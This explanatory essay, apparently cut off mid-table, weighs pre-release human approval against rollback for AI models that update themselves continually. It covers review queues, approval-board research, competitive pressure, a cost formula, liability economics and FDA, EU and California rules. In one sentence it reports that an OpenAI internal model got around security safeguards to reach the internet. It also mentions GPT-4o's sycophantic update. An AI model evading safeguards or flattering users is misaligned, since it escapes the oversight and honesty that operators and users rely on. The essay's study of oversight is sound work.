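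Undoing the model's actions can also leave harm behind. A colleague may have read a chat message and acted on it before it is deleted. If other people have edited a database since the model changed it, reversing the change may damage their work. Some reverse actions are generated by a language model and can be wrong, so a system that updates itself needs a separate, frozen model for reversals, as it does for monitoring, or tested code. The user also has to notice the mistake while it can still be undone.

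A short delay can help with some actions. An email program that holds each message for ten minutes gives the user time to cancel it, but it also makes every message ten minutes late. The delay is a small gate on a single action, and it can catch a bad update's mistakes even if nobody reviewed the update.

Undo and confinement do little about harm that comes from conversation alone. A model needs no tools or permissions to advise someone to stop taking a medicine, and if the person follows that advice, the operator cannot roll back what they did.

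## What does waiting for approval cost?

While an update waits for approval, users go without its improvements and repairs, and new training data come from a version that is already out of date.

Delayed improvement is usually the least serious drawback of waiting for approval. Suppose updates raise a coding model's task completion rate by a hypothetical 0.1 percentage points a day, and each update waits a day for approval. Users then always have yesterday's model, whose completion rate is 0.1 points lower than today's. The gap stays the same as long as the model keeps learning at the same rate during reviews.

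Delaying a repair does more harm, because the fault keeps affecting people in the meantime. Returning to an earlier approved version doesn't help if every saved version has the fault, for example when attackers discover a new way to make the model reveal private data. Skipping checks to save time is also risky, as CrowdStrike found with its settings file. In *Streamlining change approval*, DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google research group that studies software delivery, advises companies to make their normal process fast and reliable enough for emergency changes too. If the normal process is slow and emergencies have a faster route, staff may be tempted to call ordinary updates emergencies.

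### Learning during the review

An operator may want to train a new candidate, C, while a reviewer takes 24 hours to decide whether candidate B should replace the incumbent, A. If C starts from B's weights, it inherits any flaws in B, and the operator has to discard both if the reviewer rejects B. If C starts from A's weights, it lacks what B learned, so it would replace B instead of adding to it. An operator who wants each update to build on the last must therefore either pause until the reviewer decides or build on an unapproved version.

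Pausing would stretch Cursor's five-hour cycle to 29 hours. In 30 days the model would receive about 25 updates instead of 144. The shortfall would grow every day, unlike the fixed gap in the first example.

The loss may be smaller than it appears from those numbers. Jackson and colleagues describe the training signal as noisy even when the data are fresh, and they need large batches to make progress. Users keep talking to A during the pause, so each update can draw on several times as much data, though most of it comes from the previous version. The 25 larger updates might therefore achieve more than 25 ordinary ones, though probably less than 144 would.

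Cycles may also become longer for other reasons. Composer now gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. A one-day review cuts the number of updates by five-sixths when a cycle takes five hours without review, but would cut it by only a third if the cycle took two days.

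The operator can instead keep training while several reviews overlap. By the time the reviewer decides on a candidate, the operator has finished four more on top of it and nearly completed a fifth. If reviewers reject 5% of candidates, there are on average 19 approvals for each rejection, and each rejection makes the operator discard that candidate and 4.8 candidates' worth of later training. The operator keeps about 77% of the training, which gives 3.7 approved updates a day, compared with 0.8 if training pauses during each review.

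That is a large advantage, but every rejection now discards a day of other people's work, so a reviewer with mild doubts about a candidate may approve it anyway.

Building ahead also makes the training data older, because users are talking to a version about five updates behind the one in training. Engineers can partly correct for this by weighting each recorded response by the ratio of its probability under the newer version to its probability under the older one. But the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences multiply. If each of 500 tokens is 1% more likely under the newer version, the weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, and a few such responses can dominate an update. Capping the weights makes training steadier but leaves some of the mismatch uncorrected.

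### Five reviews a day are barely enough

Overlapping reviews also need enough reviewers. A five-hour cycle produces 24/5, or 4.8, candidates a day. If a team can review only five a day, candidates would wait a long time, because review times vary and the team has almost no spare capacity to catch up.

The simplest model in queueing theory treats the team as a single reviewer. Candidates arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day, and the reviewer can finish an average of μ a day, with review times that also vary at random. If μ is larger than λ, the mean time from a candidate's arrival to the decision is

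W = 1/(μ − λ).

Multiplying W by λ gives the average number of candidates in the system, including the one the reviewer is working on. With λ = 4.8, the results are:

| Capacity per day | Time the reviewer is busy | Mean time in review | Candidates in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | Keeps growing | 0.8 more every day |
| 5 | 96% | 5 days | 24 |
| 6 | 80% | 20 hours | 4 |
| 8 | 60% | 7.5 hours | 1.5 |

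At a capacity of five reviews a day, the average review takes less than five hours of work, but the candidate spends five days in the system. If one difficult case leaves five extra candidates waiting, the team needs 25 days to clear them, because its spare capacity is only 0.2 reviews a day. With a capacity of six a day, the team needs about four days.

The model somewhat overestimates delays for a training loop that runs on a schedule. If candidates arrive exactly every five hours and only the review times vary, the mean times fall to about two and a half days for a capacity of five and 11 hours for a capacity of six. But the model underestimates delays when several reviewers work in parallel, because a day-long review still takes at least a day.

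If each review takes one person a full working day, completing six reviews a day, seven days a week, requires 8.4 full-time reviewers working five days a week (6 × 7/5). A large developer could afford nine people. The tests they rely on may cost more. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that evaluating a model's checkpoints at regular intervals after release would take a lot of auditing resources. Companies may instead test the model without recreating the conditions of its use and hope that the results carry over.

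### One review for many updates

Batching updates shortens the queue. Suppose the operator submits one candidate a day, containing everything the model has learned since the last one. If a batch takes no longer to review than a single update, a team that can review five a day now decides in 1/(5 − 1) of a day, or six hours. Each update also waits about half a day on average for its batch to fill, but the total is still far below five days. The reviewer can ignore the intermediate versions, since no user will receive them.

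However, a larger batch is more likely to contain something harmful. If 5% of updates are harmful, independently of one another, a batch of five has a 23% chance of containing at least one, and a weekly batch of 34 has an 83% chance. A reviewer of weekly batches must then either reject most of them, including their good updates, or start to tolerate faults that seem minor.

Faults are also harder to trace in a batch of updates. The software company Octopus Deploy says the same of ordinary code in *Continuous Delivery Office Hours*, and adds that large batches are harder to test and that developers grow less familiar with the oldest changes. An operator who kept the intermediate checkpoints can find a single bad update by repeatedly halving the range to search. That search can mislead when a fault comes from several updates together, because it finds only the update that completed the harmful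 combination. Five updates can combine in 26 ways, counting every group of two or more. OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

### What approval boards did for software

Software companies have long faced this trade-off. At many of them, a change advisory board outside the development team has to approve important changes. DORA examined this practice in *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) by surveying almost 1,000 people who work with software.

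DORA sorted teams into four performance groups by how often they released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and how many changes failed, meaning that they degraded the service and needed a repair or rollback. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group if their organisation required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Its data also supported the idea that extra approvals make releases slower and larger, which probably makes them riskier.

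*Accelerate*, a book based on the same research programme, reported a similar result earlier, which Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes. Organisations with outside approval delivered changes and restored service more slowly, and the practice showed no correlation with their failure rate. The slower restoration suggests that repairs were also waiting for approval.

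These findings don't establish that approval boards are useless. DORA looked for correlations in a survey taken at one point in time, so the cause could run the other way. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, which would make boards more common where software was already unreliable. Low performance is also defined partly by slow releases, so a board that adds a wait is linked to it partly by definition. Respondents reported on their own organisations, and DORA found them through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so they were mostly people who already knew the methods it favours. The statistical evidence that approvals affect performance was also weaker than the evidence for most other links in DORA's main model.

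A later review, published in 2021 by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, used company records of more than a million software and system changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major ones. *FCA publishes report on implementing technology change* (2021), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that boards approved over 90% of the major changes. Teams may have submitted mostly sound changes, or the boards may have reviewed them too lightly. Telling which would require knowing how many of the refused changes would have failed.

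The FCA's results are more favorable to oversight than DORA's. Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, reports that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place longer had higher success rates. The FCA concluded that changes were more successful at firms with strong governance and risk management. Both sets of findings could be right, because good governance covers much more than a board's approval. *The New Change Management*, from the consultancy Forrester, similarly found that effective change management was strongly correlated with keeping services available, but that sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, had no correlation with availability or failure rates.

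DORA's alternative is for a colleague on the same team to check each change while automated tests look for errors. An operator of a continually learning model can't simply adopt this, because a weight update has no code for the colleague to read and no author who can explain it. DORA's measure of failure also gives no extra weight to rare disasters, so an approval board that prevented one catastrophe in ten years, and nothing else, would have looked worthless in the survey. The findings on speed probably carry over, since a queue forms in the same way whatever the reviewers are checking.

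### Waiting while rivals don't

Even a short delay might be hard to sustain if competitors don't delay too. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. An operator whose rival updates every five hours might shorten its reviews, approve more doubtful candidates or exempt more kinds of update from review. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI more acute.

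Amodei also thinks companies can resist this pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which careful practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, and rivals copy them. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company leading the race to the top also draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence.

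On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced two delays that give some idea of how long a delay a leading developer will accept. Neither is for reviewing self-updates, so they are only an analogy for pre-approval gating. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

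Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, 14 days is about 15%, and a one-day review is about 1%. OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), but this evidently didn't prevent either of them from waiting.

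Commercial pressure may have limited how long Anthropic waits. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) interprets the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that Amodei is unwilling to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says the period may grow.

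The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much these waits would delay AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median results from its model:

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, repeated for each new model throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
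| 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland reports only one estimate for the six-week training delay, which is that it postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days in the model. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because research continues during the delay, so the later training run can start with better methods. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and keeps each one from helping to develop its successors during that time. By the same reasoning, a gate that only delays release should slow progress less than one that also pauses learning.

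The estimates are very uncertain, and they concern when new abilities arrive, not how many customers a company loses. A rough calculation helps with shorter waits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, in terms of how long the tasks take skilled people. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November 2026, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/110) in d days:

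| Wait | Growth during the wait |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.6% |
| 5 days | 3% |
| 14 days | 9% |
| 6 weeks | 30% |
| 90 days | 77% |

On this measure, a company that releases everything a day late is 0.6% behind an otherwise equal rival, which few customers would notice. Even the five-day wait from the overloaded queue puts it only about 3% behind. A company that pauses its learning for each review could fall much further behind, since its rival makes almost six updates for every one it makes. The competitive argument against a gate is therefore much stronger if the gate pauses learning than if it only delays releases.

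Häggström and Lifland both criticise Anthropic's 14-day wait as too short because they want to slow AI development as a whole. Häggström calculates that even if all progress stopped during each wait, the waits for six generations of models would delay AI by only 84 days. A gate on self-updates is meant to check each update, so it needs to last long enough for a useful check, and any further delay is a drawback.

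If a law required every company to wait for approval, waiting would no longer put a company at a disadvantage to rivals under the same law, but users would still wait for improvements and repairs. The US legislation Amodei proposes would not bind developers abroad, so some competitive pressure would remain.

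## How can the two policies be compared in numbers?

To compare the policies, an operator has to express delay, harm and review costs in the same unit, here dollars. Since a gate needs rollback behind it, the practical choice is between rollback alone and rollback with a gate added. The expected value of adding the gate, per update, is

p(1 − b)(hT + K) − (1 − p)v[(1 − a)G + aL] − c.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
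|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that an update is harmful | 0.02 |
| b | False acceptance rate, the share of harmful updates that the gate passes | 0.3 |
| a | False rejection rate, the share of good updates that the gate refuses | 0.05 |
| h | Harm per hour while a harmful update is live | $20,000 |
| T | Exposure window | 96 hours |
| K | Residual harm that doesn't depend on how long the update was live | $0 or $5 million |
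| v | Value per hour of a good update | $1,000 |
| G | Wait between the update being ready and going live | 48 hours |
| L | Useful life, the time until a later update would have brought the same improvement | 720 hours |
| c | Cost of one review | $5,000 |

(G and L stood for an average gain and loss in Cheng and colleagues' condition. Here they are both times.)

The first part of the formula is the harm the gate prevents. An update is harmful with probability p, and the gate stops a harmful update with probability 1 − b. Under rollback alone, that update would have done hT of damage before the operator reverted it, plus K. A single leak of private data belongs in K, while lasting harm that grows by the hour, such as bad advice to more and more users, belongs in h.

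The second part is the loss on good updates. A good update that passes the gate arrives G hours late and loses vG in value. One that the gate refuses loses the value of its whole useful life, vL. The operator incurs c in every case. The formula omits harmful updates that get past the gate because they do the same damage under both policies.

### A worked example

All the values in the table are invented. With K at zero, they give:

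- harm prevented: 0.02 × 0.7 × 20,000 × 96 = $26,880
- loss on good updates: 0.98 × 1,000 × (0.95 × 48 + 0.05 × 720) = $79,968
- review: $5,000

The gate therefore loses about $58,000 per update. If a harmful update also leaves $5 million of residual harm, the gate prevents another $70,000 of expected harm per update (0.014 × $5 million), for a net gain of about $12,000. The break-even value of K is 58,088/0.014, or about $4.15 million.

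The gate rejects only one good update in 20, but these false rejections cause almost half of the loss on good updates, because a rejected update loses 720 hours of use and an accepted one loses 48. With K at zero, this gate would lose about $13,000 per update even if reviews took no time.

The break-even K changes a great deal with the wait and the exposure window:

| Wait for review | Exposure window 24 hours | 96 hours | 240 hours |
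|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $2.80 million | $1.36 million | Gate pays even if K is zero |
| 24 hours | $3.99 million | $2.55 million | Gate pays even if K is zero |
| 48 hours | $5.59 million | $4.15 million | $1.27 million |

Better monitoring weakens the case for a gate, and faster review strengthens it. The table is for a model that keeps learning during reviews. If learning pauses, the loss on good updates is larger.

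### A test on thirteen data streams

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off in small classifiers, which sort records on subjects such as flights, weather and electricity into categories. The right answers change over time, so a model that never retrains gets worse. Their system, RAR, retrains when three conditions hold: software has detected a change, enough recent examples have known answers, and the current model has become less accurate. If it detects a change but either of the other conditions fails, it alerts staff and keeps the current model.

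Each retrained model goes through a two-stage canary release, handling a fifth of the traffic and then all of it, while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. RAR rolls back if the new model does clearly worse or the incoming data look corrupt. It therefore combines an automatic gate with rollback, without human approval.

A policy's score is its number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. Sadeghian and colleagues measure the penalty for one retraining in wrong predictions, so if the penalty is 100, a retraining has to prevent 100 errors to offset it. An alert carries 5% of that penalty and a rollback 20%.

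RAR did not beat the simpler policies everywhere, contrary to the researchers' expectation. At a price of 1, retraining on a schedule or at every detected change had the best or joint-best average score on all 13 streams. Removing RAR's canary, and with it the rollback, raised the score on 11 streams, lowered it on one and didn't change it on the other. Adding the same canary to the policy that retrains at every detected change lowered that policy's score on 11 streams. The canary rejected many new models that would have helped, with about 57 rollbacks per run on the forest-cover data. In the formula's terms, the loss from false rejections was greater than the harm that the canary prevented.

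RAR did better when the price of retraining was high. On four streams, it beat scheduled retraining, retraining at every detected change, and never retraining over a range of prices. On one of them, the range ran from 41 to 1,013. Retraining freely was better below that range, and never retraining was better above it. The other nine streams either had no such range or had one only for some samples of canary examples. A rival policy used a calculation much like the one above, retraining only when the expected gain covered the price, and beat RAR on 10 streams at prices of 1 and 10.

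The results also illustrate the relation between G and L. Even if the gate accepts an update, it helps little when review takes up most of its useful life. RAR needs about 6,400 examples to get from a change in the data to a fully approved new model. On the four streams where the data changed too quickly or continuously for that, RAR did worse than retraining at every detected change on three and equally well on the fourth. On the three streams where changes were far enough apart, RAR did better on two, though one of those advantages disappeared with a different type of classifier.

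This study counts every wrong prediction equally, so no update can cause a disaster, and K is zero by construction. The study therefore supports the half of the worked example in which the gate does worse than rollback. In addition, 12 of the 13 streams come from only five original datasets, and the classifiers are far simpler than a language model.

### When the gate and the monitor miss the same faults

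The formula multiplies the average catch rate by the average harm. That is correct only if the gate is equally likely to catch mild and severe faults. Suppose half of the harmful updates have obvious faults, which monitoring finds in 12 hours and which leave no residual harm. The other half have subtle faults, which take 180 hours to find and leave $10 million of residual harm. The averages are still 96 hours and $5 million, and the gate still catches 70% overall:

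| What the gate catches | Value of the gate per update |
|---|---|
| 70% of each kind | Gains $12,000 |
| All obvious faults, 40% of subtle ones | Loses $28,000 |
| 40% of obvious faults, all subtle ones | Gains $52,000 |

An operator who knew only the 70% figure could not tell which row applied. The middle row is likely if the gate and the monitor use the same tests or user ratings, because the gate then mostly stops updates that monitoring would have caught within hours. If both had relied on user ratings, they would have missed the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

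There is little direct evidence on whether two checks miss the same problems. The closest comes from Sadeghian and colleagues, who tested two kinds of deliberately corrupted data. A filter on the incoming data caught 99.9% of the blatant kind but only 0.5% of a subtle kind designed to evade it. The canary, which ran after the filter and judged accuracy instead, triggered a rollback after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs on the subtle data. A second check of a different kind therefore did react to what the first had missed. Even so, RAR scored about 26,000 below the policy of retraining at every detected change, which scored about 327,000, partly because RAR trained its new models on fewer examples.

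More data would not necessarily have helped the canary. In one comparison, a better sampling method made its accuracy estimate 2.3 times less variable, but the overall score did not improve. Sadeghian and colleagues explain that a few hundred examples may not represent the next 10,000, however precisely the canary measures them. A gate and a monitor that both judge an update by its first few hours would share this weakness. Reviewers can add more by looking for faults that monitoring finds late or never.

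### Two numbers that nobody knows

Even a careful operator can estimate p only roughly. If 4 of its last 200 updates were found to be harmful, the estimate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. With K at $5 million, the gate loses about $62,000 per update at the lower end and gains about $160,000 at the upper end. The count also leaves out harmful updates that nobody has discovered.

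K is even harder to estimate, because its average may depend on events that have never happened. An average of $5 million could mean that every harmful update leaves about $5 million of residual harm, or that one in 1,000 leaves $5 billion and the rest leave none. The formula gives the same answer for both. But in the second case, a disaster comes once in 50,000 updates, or about every 28 years at one update every five hours. Until then, the operator would see a K of zero in the records and a gate that wastes $58,000 each time.

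Past losses are a poor guide to K, so it has to be estimated mainly from what the model could do. If limits on spending and permissions kept all residual harm below $1 million, the gate in the example would not be worth having. The average may also be the wrong thing to calculate, because it treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5 billion as equal to a certain loss of $5 million. A company that the larger loss would bankrupt has good reason to consider the first risk worse.

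### Waiting to learn, or releasing to learn

Economists have a standard argument for caution about irreversible choices. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed it for decisions about the natural environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Fisher (1997) restates it for a tract of land in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Development is permanent, and the owner can either develop the land now or decide next period, when the benefits will be known.

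Suppose that developed land will turn out to be worth either $10 million more or $10 million less than preserved land, with equal chances. On average the difference is zero. But an owner who waits will develop only in the good case, which is worth 0.5 × $10 million, or $5 million. Developing now gives up that $5 million, so the profit from the first period has to exceed it. In general, if D is the uncertain advantage of development, the value of keeping the choice open is

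E[max(D, 0)] − max(E[D], 0),

where E stands for the average. This option value is never negative, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

By this argument, a small expected benefit does not justify releasing a self-update if the harm would be permanent and waiting would reveal more. The argument fits a model with a large K fairly well, but its account of learning fits badly. The landowner learns by waiting, whereas an operator who holds an update in a queue for 48 hours learns nothing unless somebody tests it, and some faults appear only with real users. Release is also only partly irreversible, since the operator can restore the old weights.

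*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) makes the opposite assumption about learning, that the effects of an activity become known only if someone undertakes it. A regulator can block the activity in advance. If the regulator allows it, they see the effects and then decide whether to have it undone at a cost k. The paper's main example is Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, which the European Commission approved in 2014 after analysing hypothetical scenarios.

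They show that the regulator should block an activity in advance only if its expected effect is negative and undoing it would cost more than a certain threshold. For an invented update, suppose there is a 40% chance that it brings $1 million of benefit a week and a 60% chance that it does $1 million of damage a week. The average is a loss of $0.2 million a week. The operator releases it, learns after one week which kind it is, and keeps a good one for ten more weeks. In millions of dollars, the expected value is

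−0.2 + 10 × 0.4 × 1 − 0.6k = 3.8 − 0.6k.

Releasing this update is worthwhile unless undoing it costs more than about $6.3 million. If a bad update also leaves residual harm K, the last term becomes 0.6(k + K), so k + K must stay below that threshold. A gate that rejected every update with a negative average would miss such chances to learn.

This model is also too optimistic about learning, because it assumes that the regulator sees the true effect after one period. A subtle fault in a language model may stay hidden for months. The model leaves out tests before release, so it compares release with a ban rather than with a review. Ottaviani and Wickelgren warn outside regulators that a firm may deliberately make its activity costly to undo. An AI company could do this by building other products on an update before the regulator has judged it.

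Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, allow learning both before and after release. Testing costs money, while live use provides evidence at no direct cost but does harm if the product is bad. The best policy has three thresholds for the probability that the product is good. The decision maker gives up on a product if the probability falls to the lowest threshold during testing, releases it if the probability rises to the highest, and later withdraws it if the probability falls to the middle one. A live product can therefore stay in use on evidence that would not have been enough to release it.

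Part of the reason is that withdrawal in this model is final and ends all learning. An AI operator can withdraw an update and test it again, so it has less reason to be lenient with a doubtful one. Withdrawal in the main model also leaves nothing behind, which amounts to setting K to zero.

### Who pays for the harm

The formula doesn't specify whose losses go into K. A company that decides for itself may count only the harm it expects to pay for. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares safety rules that apply in advance with liability, under which the injurer pays afterwards. Shavell identifies four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

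A formal version, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows how the second and third weaken liability. If harm H would lead to a lawsuit with probability q, and the company has assets y, it acts as if the harm were only q × min(H, y). In the $5 billion disaster, a company with $1 billion in assets and a 50% chance of being sued would count only $0.5 billion, a tenth of the harm. Its average K would be $0.5 million instead of $5 million, so by its own accounts the gate would lose about $51,000 per update, even though it gains society $12,000.

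In Shavell's model, regulation's weakness is that the regulator can't observe each company's risk, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Combining regulation with liability is usually best unless liability is very weak or works perfectly. When the two are combined, the standard can be lower than under regulation alone, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires.

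This supports compulsory approval mainly for updates whose harm could exceed the company's assets or would be hard to trace to it. For small harms with identifiable victims, liability alone gives the operator a reason to choose a sensible mixture of gating and rollback. Rollback differs from liability because it stops the harm without compensating anyone, and an operator can adopt gating or rollback with no regulator involved. Shavell's basic model also assumes that companies know how much harm they could do, whereas the developer of a continually learning model may not know this any better than the regulator. In his model, the regulator sets a general standard once. Reviewing every candidate separately would avoid the faults of a uniform standard, but it would be expensive at almost five candidates a day from each company.

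Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study the case where the risk is uncertain. They find that taxing developers for the harm their systems do to society doesn't produce the best outcome if developers hold different beliefs about the risk and the regulator can't observe those beliefs. They propose instead that the regulator choose between immediate release and a trial in a sandbox, a restricted setting, and then use the results of the trial to decide between public release and withdrawal.

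## Can a whole class of updates be approved in advance?

An operator that can't review every candidate update separately could instead ask people to approve one plan for a whole class of updates. The plan states what kind of change the operator may make, how far it may go and which tests each update has to pass. Software runs the tests, and an update that passes goes live without a separate sign-off. If an update fails or falls outside the plan, the operator discards it or sends it for individual approval.

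Approving a class of updates in advance could save reviewers a lot of work. A model that updates every five hours produces 144 candidates in 30 days. If 5% of them fall outside the plan, reviewers check only about seven. But a mistake in the plan matters more than a mistake about a single candidate, because a gap in the plan lets through every bad update that fits the gap.

### Change control plans for medical devices

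US law already allows advance approval of planned changes to medical devices. Manufacturers normally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without asking again.

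According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance that the FDA reissued in August 2025, a plan for a device that uses AI should have three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes planned and the performance that the changed device must reach.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
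- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

A hypothetical plan for software that detects skin cancer might allow retraining on images from new cameras, as long as the software still finds at least 95% of melanomas in a separate test set.

A manufacturer usually needs a new submission if it makes a significant change that the plan doesn't describe, or makes a described change without following the protocol. It also needs one to change the plan itself. Departing from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

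The rules also stop changes made under a plan from automatically becoming the standard for other devices. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a plan, they must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes were made under that plan. A changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

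The guidance covers software that changes its model automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. It remains unclear how a manufacturer can describe specific changes in advance when nobody knows how each day's data will change the model. This problem is manageable for a device with one narrow task, because a pass mark such as detecting 95% of melanomas covers most of what matters. But a general assistant has thousands of uses, and a daily update could affect any of them.

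### The European Union and California

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does this assessment itself, so the approval can come from the company rather than an outside body. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after release, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

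Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, a hiring model that learns from the careers of people it recommended has no data on how the people it rejected would have done. Providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible, and take measures against any that remain.

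No provider has to comply with these provisions yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028. For those products, the European Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements where product law protects people equally well.

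The delay was partly because the technical standards for complying with the Act were late. Without them, it is hard to tell how precisely a provider must describe a change for it to count as predetermined. A promise to keep accuracy above 90% would cover almost any daily update, including one that made the system worse for a small group of applicants. If providers had to list the exact changes instead, almost every update learned from experience would be excluded.

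California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires disclosure, not approval. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so they set the threshold themselves. If a developer compared each version only with the previous day's, a model could change substantially over a year without triggering a report.

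SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and each update adds 10²³. At one update every five hours, it becomes a frontier model after about 100 updates, or three weeks, even though the update that crosses the threshold need not differ from earlier ones.

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that continual learning undermines any rule that treats a model as a finished product. Compute thresholds become a poorer guide to what a model can do, and audits go out of date. If every user's copy learns separately, there could be at least as many models as users. As one response, Wilf-Townsend considers regulating how developers let their models change. Approving classes of updates would do this, but only if someone can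 show that an update stayed within its class.

### Declaring where an update will act

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a method for producing this evidence, which they call declared change envelopes. The envelope is the set of inputs on which the developer intends the update to change the model's answers. The method has five steps:

1. Commit. Before training, the developer writes a rule that sorts every possible input into or out of the region, such as "medical questions", and publishes a hash of it.
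2. Train the candidate.
3. Shadow. The candidate receives the same traffic as the incumbent, but users see only the incumbent's answers.
4. Count. Among inputs outside the region, software counts how often the two versions make different decisions. This share is the leakage.
5. Certify. A statistical test shows, with a chosen confidence, that leakage is below a limit such as 5%.

The hash prevents the developer from choosing the region to fit whatever changed. The region also has to be small, because if it included every input, the update would have no leakage. The test only compares two models, so nobody needs to know the right answers.

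A limit on all changes would not do the same job. Let m be the share of traffic inside the region, and let a and λ be the shares of decisions that change inside and outside it. The overall share of changed decisions is

ma + (1 − m)λ.

In one of Usama and Qadir's updates, 8.9% of the traffic was inside the region, and 23.7% of decisions there changed. Those changes alone amount to 2.1% of all decisions, so a 2% limit on changes across all traffic would block the update even if it changed no decisions outside the region.

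Certification can be quick when leakage is low. To show with 95% confidence that leakage is below 2%, any test needs at least 149 inputs with no changed decisions. Usama and Qadir's most efficient test needs 172 such inputs and lets the operator check the results continuously. If the true leakage is 1%, it typically needs about 1,070 inputs. An ordinary confidence limit is unsafe under repeated checking. In a simulation that recalculated the limit after every five inputs, 33% of updates with exactly 2% leakage received a certificate, instead of the intended 5%.

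### Most changes fell outside the region

Usama and Qadir tested the method mainly on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small language models, with LoRA, a common kind of adapter. One update taught medicine, another taught law, and a "policy" update taught the model to file science and technology news under business. With ordinary training, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared region. The table shows one run of each update, with leakage before and after a remedy called anchoring:

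| Model and update | Changed decisions inside the region | Leakage, ordinary training | Leakage, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 33.5% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
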